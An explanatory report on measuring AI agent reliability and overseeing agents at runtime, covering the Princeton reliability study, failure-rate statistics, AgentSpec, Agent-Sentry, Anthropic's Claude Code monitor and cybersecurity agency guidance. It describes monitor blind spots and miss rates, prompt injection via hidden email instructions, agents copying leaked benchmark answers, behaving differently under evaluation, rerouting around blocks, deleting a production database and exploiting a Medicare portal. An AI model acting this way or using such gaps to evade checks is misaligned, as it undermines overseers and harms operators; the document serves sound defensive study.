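Two hypothetical agents that each succeed on seven tasks in ten show why separate measures are needed. Agent A always states 70% confidence. Agent B states 95% confidence when it succeeds and 30% when it fails.

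| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but a technician has to check every answer to catch its mistakes. With agent B, whose calibration is worse, the technician can catch every mistake by checking only the answers with confidence below 50%.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially in the Claude family. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the answers a model was most confident in barely raised accuracy for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

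The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and has a calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination score is only 0.54. A plant that checked only this agent's less confident answers would find only slightly more errors than if it checked the same number at random.

Other ways of estimating confidence might work better. A separate model could examine the trace, or a developer could train a program to predict failure from past runs. The researchers chose self-assessment because it takes few resources and because users of commercial models usually can't inspect the models' internal calculations. The results therefore don't show how well better tools could predict an agent's failures.

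### Why the safety score stands apart

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × mean severity)

Severity has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a run with several violations counts only the worst. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs, with a mean severity of 0.5, scores

1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

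An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that causes the most serious kind of damage in 1% of runs. A company might accept the first agent but refuse to use the second.

For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score. Including it could even raise a dangerous agent's score. If an agent scored 0.80 each on consistency, robustness and predictability, adding 0.99 for safety would raise its average to about 0.85. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

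The most recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong amounts, such as excessive refunds. The researchers report that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this depends partly on how they converted the judge's scores. The judge rated errors from 0 to 10 and had instructions to class exposed personal data and security problems as "high", at 6 to 8. The conversion counts scores up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Only errors the judge called "critical", such as destroyed data, receive the full weight of 1.

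The judge was also an older model, GPT-4o, and the researchers list human validation as future work. The earlier results on using LLMs to judge factual support are a reason for caution, because a judge that misses violations makes an agent look safer than it is.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while this score improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

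The dashboard covers the same 15 agents as the final paper. The newest model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. After the preprint, the team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's consistency also depended heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page lists it as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, which is probably GAIA, since agents were generally less consistent there.

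The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends somewhat on how the two are scaled. The agent with the highest overall reliability has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability score of 0.87, while the agent with the lowest has 16.7% and 0.69. The difference is 58 percentage points in accuracy but only 0.18 in reliability. Reliability scores have less room to rise, however, because even weak agents score well on robustness. The better agent closes about 70% of the weaker agent's distance to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw scores. The individual measures are better evidence for the claim, since discrimination on GAIA did not improve at all.

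### Errors in the benchmarks

Checking an agent against an answer key works only if the key is correct. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, the agents were much more accurate and appeared better calibrated on the verified tasks. An agent that solves a task and states high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

On GAIA, some agents could find the answers without solving the tasks. The Princeton team audited its own test software and found that a file in a directory open to the agent contained the correct answer. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The final version removes the answers and the name, and blocks common sites that host them. A copied answer is the same as one the agent worked out, so the final answer could not have revealed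 the problem, but the trace shows which file or page the agent opened.

The audit also found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because the software lacked a component to read it. An agent that fails all five runs of a task counts as perfectly consistent, so this defect would have raised the consistency scores while lowering accuracy. When an agent always fails a task, a tester should first check that it had what it needed to complete it.

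### What testing can prove about rare failures

The maintenance agent's error rate could be as high as about 1% even after 300 flawless tests. This bound comes from a short calculation. If the true probability of failure is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if the agent failed in 1% of runs or more, 300 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here.

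For any number of runs *n*, the bound is the value of *q* for which (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *q* is small, this is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

If each run took five minutes, the study's time limit for a τ-bench task, 30,000 runs would take 2,500 hours of running time, which is feasible if many are run in parallel. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs, or more than 28,000 years of running time. A single failure in 300 runs would also raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

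The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often are not. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs, but if an agent always does the same thing on a given task, the repetitions add no information about new tasks. A perfect result would then support a bound of 11% rather than 2.3%.

The test runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred questions about pumps with a single manual don't show how the agent handles pumps with two conflicting manuals. A change of model, instructions or tools can make the old results invalid. Testers must also recognise each failure. If an LLM judge detects only half of them, 300 runs without a detected failure support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%.

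A plant can get more from its tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose records show that one request in 100 concerns a pump with conflicting manuals. If the agent passes 300 independent tests with such requests, it fails on at most about 1% of them, at the same confidence. These requests then contribute at most about one failure per 10,000 requests overall, and establishing this takes 300 runs instead of 30,000. The method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the plant needs monitoring while the agent operates and protection that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a controller that rejects any limit above 12 bar.

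### What the study leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design for each benchmark, so the results describe each model in combination with the software around it. With different software, the models could rank differently. The study excluded deliberate attacks. It set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, which removes a major source of variation, so an operator who uses a higher setting should expect less consistency than the study found.

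Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The study's scores are not probabilities of this kind, so a reliability score of 0.87 does not mean that the agent works 87% of the time. The researchers argue that the classical definition can't yet be applied directly to AI agents, because nobody has defined the full range of tasks and conditions the agents will meet, or even what counts as a failure in every case. For example, an agent might reach the right result through a forbidden step.

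The paper also claims that its measures could have given warning of several well-known failures. In one, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy excluded this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The researchers argue that calibration tests would have revealed that the chatbot's confidence did not match its accuracy. This is plausible, but they did not test the chatbot. If it gave the same wrong answer every time, a consistency test would have missed the error, but comparing the answer with the airline's policy page would have exposed it.

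High consistency is not always desirable. A tool for generating ideas should produce different ones each time, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Varied outcomes have no such benefit for an agent that sets pressure limits. The researchers therefore let users change the weights of the measures or leave some out.

### Whether greater capability makes these measures redundant

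Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that an operator can exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. One objection is that better models will solve the problem anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and also perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

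The formulas make the objection somewhat stronger than this reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum rises from 0.04 at a success rate of 60% to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. For an agent that always states 100% confidence, it equals the success rate. Two of the measures are therefore less independent of capability than the paper claims. The four agents with the highest reliability scores on the dashboard are also the four most accurate.

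But accuracy does not limit how much damage the remaining failures can do. An agent that succeeds in 99% of runs may misspell a pump's name in the other 1%, or it may set a dangerous pressure. An agent can also reach the right final state in every run but break a rule on the way, as many of the successful agents did in the tests by Cao and colleagues. And a success rate measured with carefully worded questions does not show how the agent will respond to a technician who types in a hurry.

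How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how the operator uses it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that companies could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a trial into production.

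## Detecting deviations while an agent operates: AgentSpec and Agent-Sentry

Tests before deployment can't cover every situation, so operators also need to check an agent while it works. A runtime monitor is a program or model that examines an agent's actions as it operates and can stop them. The policy checks in FIDES and CaMeL do this using labels on data. With AgentSpec, people write rules in advance that describe unacceptable actions. Agent-Sentry learns from recorded runs what normal actions look like and blocks those that differ too much.

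### A rule against destructive database commands

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing rules. Each rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The condition is a set of yes-or-no tests that must all be true for the rule to apply. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

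A company could protect its production database with this rule:

```
rule @stop_destructive_database_command
trigger
    DatabaseCommand
check
    is_destructive_cmd
    !is_test_database
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose an agent tries to run DROP TABLE bookings, which deletes the bookings table. AgentSpec intercepts the request before the tool runs. The first test recognises DROP as destructive. The second looks for the database in the company's list of test databases and doesn't find it. Both conditions are true, so AgentSpec ends the run and the database never receives the command.

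A programmer has to write the function behind each test, and the rule catches only what these functions detect. A simple version of the first test might check for DROP, TRUNCATE and DELETE, but it would miss an UPDATE command that sets every price to zero. The trigger can also be too narrow. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database through a request to the hosting company, so a rule triggered by database commands would not have applied. The second test must use the company's list rather than the agent's description of the database, because the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

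### Results for code, robots and cars

For the code agent, Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote 25 rules, one for each type of risk in the public dataset RedCode-Exec. These risks include copying sensitive files and installing untrusted software. The researchers gave the agent 30 risky instructions of each type, 750 in total. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%.

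According to the paper's summary, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The published counts support this figure only if two types of risk are excluded, for which the agent wrote 58 programs without the requested flaw. With those types excluded, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the programs they missed involved side channels, which leak a secret indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 such programs.

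The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. All the instructions in this test asked for something risky, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

For household robots, the researchers used SafeAgentBench, a set of hazardous and safe tasks. The agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which prevented the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

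The driving test used eight scenarios in which the Apollo driving software had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With AgentSpec, the car complied in every run. The rules came from FixDrive, an earlier project designed to correct these violations. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can enforce such rules, but not that the car would obey the law in other situations.

### Machine-written rules and delay

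The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. For the code and robot tests, they gave o1 10% of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.3% of the risky code. In the driving test, where o1 received no such examples, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

For robots, the paper reports that 95.6% of the tasks the rules blocked were hazardous (precision) and that the rules blocked 71.0% of all hazardous tasks (recall). Elsewhere it gives 95.6% as the share of hazardous tasks blocked, which contradicts the recall figure.

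Some machine-written rules were too narrow, such as one meant to protect configuration files that covered only files like those in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so stopped the robot from watering a houseplant. A person who knows the work should therefore review such rules before use.

AgentSpec adds little delay. Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, in runs that averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively. If the response involves a person or another model, the delay depends on how long they take to reply.

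### Learning normal behaviour with Agent-Sentry

People can write rules only for dangers they have thought of. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recorded runs to set limits on an agent's behaviour, mainly to stop prompt injection. It records whether each argument in a tool call came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted source such as an incoming email. It focuses particularly on sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers.

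It then checks each action in up to three steps:

1. A classifier, trained on legitimate and attacked runs, examines the sequence of tool calls and the origin of the arguments. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the action if this is below 0.33 and blocks it if it is 0.66 or higher.
2. If the probability lies in between, Agent-Sentry looks up certain sensitive arguments, such as recipients, in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
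3. An LLM judge decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request and short extracts from any untrusted sources.

In one test case, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but the agent encounters a hidden instruction to email someone. The user sometimes writes to this person, so a plain list of permitted addresses would either allow the attack or block legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from an untrusted tool result, not from the user. The judge then blocks the email because the user did not ask for one.

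### Attacks blocked and legitimate work preserved

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying 5,380 recorded runs from seven simulated agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping. Of these, 3,299 were legitimate and 2,081 contained successful attacks. They trained the system on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. They also tested it on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, without training it on any of those runs.

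| Test and version | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset, trained classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Original tasks, trained classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Original tasks, version with hand-designed patterns | 95.0% | 79.1% |

On the unfamiliar tasks, the version with the trained classifier blocked more than a third of legitimate runs. Many of these tasks tell the agent to take a recipient or an amount from a file. A system trained mostly on requests that state at least one such detail can mistake this for an attack. Some tasks also used new sequences of tools. A company that gives its agent a new kind of work should expect more false blocks until it has recorded enough legitimate examples.

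The paper's summary reports better figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. But the researchers built the patterns and the list of known values from the same runs they used for testing, so these figures don't measure how well the system handles new work. In their own comparison on these tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs.

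Replaying recorded runs makes comparisons fair because every version receives the same actions. But a recorded agent can't respond to a block, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task. Agent-Sentry added an average of 0.073 seconds per run, since only 3.1% of its decisions needed the LLM judge. The paper is one of the unrefereed preprints in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

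Agent-Sentry first relies on the agent's model to name the source of each argument. Ordinary software then checks whether the value appears in that source. This catches some wrong sources, but the researchers acknowledge that unreliable answers from the model can still cause errors. They also expect Agent-Sentry to miss attacks that look like normal data, such as a realistic invoice with the attacker's account number.

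Earlier behaviour is also a poor guide if it was wrong or circumstances have changed. If a supplier closes a bank account, the old number stays on the list of known values until somebody removes it. If the maintenance agent had set pump P-12 to 16 bar in many earlier runs, that setting could look normal even after the new manual lowered the limit to 12 bar.

### The agent's own uncertainty

An agent may show signs of uncertainty before it fails. A monitor can measure this uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The Princeton study's calibration tests instead used confidence scores that the models stated after finishing each task.

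*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 measures of uncertainty over completed runs to tell failures from successes. The best discrimination score was 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The method can help an operator choose which finished runs to review, but many failures would still look like successes.

A warning can help stop a run only if it comes before the run ends. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined long research tasks and compared the agent's confidence at the last step with its average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence was 15 percentage points higher at the end of correct runs and 6 points lower at the end of incorrect ones. Earlier uncertainty predicted failure poorly, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search and started another, so an agent that is uncertain halfway through may still find the right answer.

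*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports earlier detection with a method that tracks uncertainty through dependent steps instead of treating the run as a simple sequence. This may help when a doubtful search result influences a much later decision. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents also make early, irreversible mistakes with high confidence. A monitor based on an agent's uncertainty will not stop it from deleting a production database that it is confident is a test copy.

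### A second model that reads the trace

A second model can look for errors the agent did not notice. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 148 traces of web research and programming tasks. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in the traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The researchers then asked eight models to identify each error's type and the step where it occurred.

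The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the programming traces. Joint accuracy counts an error only if both its type and its location are correct. For location alone, the model scored 55% and 24%. The length of the traces contributed to the low scores. The programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process, and accuracy tended to fall as traces became longer.

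TRAIL is more relevant to investigating where a completed run went wrong than to monitoring an agent while it operates. About 42% of the marked errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow an instruction, and many had little effect, so these scores don't mean that a monitor would miss 82% or 95% of dangerous actions. A runtime monitor also has an easier task when it only has to decide whether to allow the next action.

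Newer methods do better on the same traces. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) has a model examine each trace over several sessions, collecting evidence before it reaches a verdict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method's joint accuracy on the research traces was 19 percentage points higher than that of the better of two simpler methods using the same model, but it cost two to three times as much. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, it still beat both simpler methods running on Sol and cost about half as much as they did. How a model searches the trace can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

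Finding the decisive mistake remains difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 34% for its own method, the best in its comparison. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark with 1,423 runs, including 538 without errors, which can be used to measure how often a judge reports a mistake where there is none.

### Checking one action at a time

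Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model-based monitor that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the monitor that a dangerous action is safe, and keeps instructions hidden in documents from reaching the monitor. It also means the monitor can't check whether the agent took a tool-call argument from a real search result or invented it.

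A fast filter examines each action first, and a slower check reviews only what the filter flags. The complete monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

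The wording of a monitor's instructions can also change its performance. When Sequeira and colleagues used only their LLM judge, carefully adjusting its instructions raised the share of attacks it blocked from 75.5% to 95.4%. Developers have found that model-based monitors miss some harmful actions in adversarial tests.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent carries out a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

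- Real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor therefore raises about 10,100 alarms, and more than 99% of them are false. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person about 168 hours, or four working weeks. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

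The same calculation with Anthropic's published rates shows what the second check contributes:

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's fast filter only | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's complete monitor | 83 | about 4,000 | 2.0% |

The second check removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions. Whether the check is worthwhile for a company depends on how much damage those actions could do.

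Checking only actions that can cause serious harm is often a better way to reduce false alarms. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Fixed rules then block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, while a person decides the rest. If only 10,000 of the million actions in the example could cause serious harm, and these included all 100 harmful ones, a monitor that checked only those 10,000 would raise 95 real alarms and 99 false ones. But someone has to sort the actions correctly, because the monitor would not check a harmful action classed as low-risk.

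### Blocking an action without ending the run

A monitor can block a single action and let the agent continue. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system escalates to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

Ending the run after every alarm would waste a great deal of legitimate work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 harmless actions is

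1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of such runs would end unnecessarily. Letting the agent continue avoids this, but the agent may then reach the same harmful result by another route. After one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, the agent tried a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. A monitor therefore has to check what each new action would do, not just whether it repeats a blocked command.

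### How carefully people review requests

Asking a person for approval works only if that person examines the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

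The testers also became less careful over time, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding their decisions to the monitor's would have made little difference, because the testers caught only six commands that the monitor allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a production system. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its monitor the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference may mean that people review one plan more carefully than many separate commands, but the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness,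 since most actions are harmless.

Many users avoid reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not the files it will delete.

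*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that an agent's request should show whether the action is reversible. If the maintenance agent asks to set P-12 to 16 bar, the request could also show the current limit of 12 bar, the manual that gives the new figure, and whether that manual is still in force. The technician could then spot the mistake without opening the trace.

A monitor can also reduce the number of requests for human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model screened 18 actions and referred ten to a person, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This small, prepared set gives little indication of how many harmful actions the model would miss in real work.

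### Undoing an action

Rolling back means restoring the system to its state before the action. This makes late detection less harmful if a usable copy exists. Anthropic's monitor skips changes to files within a coding project because the project's version history lets people review them. AgentSpec can respond with a predefined action, so a company could use a rule to make a backup before each risky command.

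Restoring an old copy can also remove legitimate changes made since it was saved. If PocketOS had been forced to rely on its three-month-old backup, it would have had to reconstruct three months of bookings. Some effects can't be undone with any backup, so the actions that cause them need to be checked beforehand. An operator can't recall confidential information that someone has already read, or repair a burst seal by restoring the controller's old settings.

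### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an agent midway leaves the system in whatever state the previous steps produced. Suppose an agent moves customer records by deleting each one from the old database and then adding it to the new one. If a monitor stops the agent between these steps, a record is missing from both databases. Similarly, stopping a household robot after it turns on a stove leaves the stove on.

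In one of the driving tests by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, the car committed a violation by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle instead of changing lanes. One of o1's rules made the car brake suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The researchers' own rule applied when the vehicle ahead was less than ten metres away and adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking, so the car could respond more smoothly.

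Unnecessary interventions can also spoil a good run. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, intervening at a random step in successful runs lowered the average score with every method tested. A monitor that raises many false alarms could therefore cause failures in runs that would have succeeded.

Engineers can prepare for this by defining a safe state for each system and a way to reach it that doesn't depend on the agent. For P-12, the controller could return the pressure limit to 12 bar, reject further changes from the agent and keep the pump running. Switching the pump off would also protect the seal, but a reactor that relies on the pump for cooling water could overheat.

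## Rules for deployment: critical-infrastructure guidance and a proposal for finance

Very little binding law specifies which of these checks an operator should use. Cybersecurity agencies have published guidance on AI agents, but organisations do not have to follow it. In finance, researchers have proposed a standard way to describe what an agent may do and to test whether it stays within those limits. The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply before December 2027.

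### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One partner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced its release on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It groups the risks of agents into five categories:

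| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its work requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets up permissions or boundaries badly | A customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps acting on an outdated decision |
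| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and other agents treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused an outcome | Several agents process a payment, and their separate logs do not show where the mistake arose |

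The categories overlap. For example, the deletion at PocketOS involved a token with too much access, a hosting service that did not require confirmation, and an agent that apparently guessed.

### Advice on sources, logs and tests

The agencies advise that agents should consider how trustworthy a data source is and show where the key parts of a response came from. Operators should confirm critical facts against several sources. The agencies also warn that an agent with access to documents may still answer from its training without making this clear.

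Following this advice might not give the right limit for pump P-12, because three copies of the old manual would look like several sources for 16 bar. The guidance contains no instruction for organisations to record which document is in force. Letting the agent judge whether a source is trustworthy is also a weak safeguard, because the models Pradhan and Goley tested gave weight to impossible statistics. Integrity labels that a program enforces outside the model would be a more reliable way to follow the same advice.

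The agencies recommend logging by default which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The OpenTelemetry conventions make logging the retrieved content optional. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. This protects the logs from the agent, but protecting them from an operator who wants to hide a mistake would require a tamper-evident log. The agencies acknowledge that full logs are large and repetitive, and recommend storage-efficient methods that keep critical information, but they do not specify which information is critical.

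The agencies want organisations to test agents in an isolated environment before deployment and to keep testing them afterwards. Testers should vary the tools, the model, the agent's degree of autonomy and the presence of other agents. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests. They set no pass mark, number of runs or acceptable failure rate, so two companies could both claim to follow the guidance while holding very different evidence.

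### Permissions and approvals

Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials when the agent needs them and rechecking the agent's authority at every request. They also advise replacing permanent passwords and tokens with ones that expire when the job is done. If PocketOS had followed this advice, its files would not have contained a permanent token for the whole account.

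Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples of such actions include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it appears.

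The guidance does not address reviewers who stop paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved about 86% of the dangerous commands inserted among ordinary requests. An organisation could therefore require human approval for every high-impact action, as the agencies recommend, and still miss most of the harmful ones.

### Assume unexpected behaviour and start with low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, contains the same advice. Until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They should therefore put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In a follow-up on 24 July, ASD's ACSC (2026) also called for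 ways to interrupt or halt an agent during a task.

For the chemical plant, this means working out what harm a wrong answer could cause before connecting the agent to anything. The agent could begin by answering technicians' questions without write access. If it does well, it could draft changes to the controller for an engineer to approve. The agencies support such gradual increases in autonomy. But setting a pressure limit is not a low-risk task, so a strict reading of the guidance rules out letting an agent do it alone.

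The agencies also give detailed advice on high-impact actions, which an agent restricted to low-risk work should rarely take. They may expect many organisations to use agents for riskier work, since they observe that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. They advise organisations to consider other solutions first where possible, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

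Low-risk tasks can also be hard to identify in advance. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for a published statistic, which most people would have put in the lowest category. The danger came from its live access to the internet and its ability to exploit a weakness there. An organisation therefore has to classify a task by what the agent can reach as well as by what the user wants.

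### AI in operational technology

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as the controller of P-12. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published separate guidance on OT, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025). CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) reports that the guidance sets out four principles, the first of which is to understand the particular risks of AI in these systems. The New Zealand agency NCSC-NZ summarises two others as establishing governance, including continuous testing, and building in safety through human oversight and incident plans.

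CISA and ASD's ACSC name two risks that receive little attention in the guidance on agents. One is that an AI model of a physical process drifts over time. Suppose that when pump P-12 was new, the plant trained a program to predict its seal temperature. As the pump wears, the predictions become less accurate, even though nobody has changed the program or its data source. The other is that AI bypasses a safety process, for example by restarting a pump without the inspection that normally comes first.

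The OT guidance covers AI in general and aims to help operators integrate it safely into equipment that provides essential services. The guidance on agents is more restrictive. It recommends using them only for low-risk tasks and refers readers to the OT document for advice on governance. Together, the documents allow for a program that warns of a worn bearing but advise against letting an agent run the pump. Both are guidance, so ignoring them would not in itself break the law.

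### Ten practices for incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which gives voluntary advice on agents that do things nobody told them to do. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

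| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
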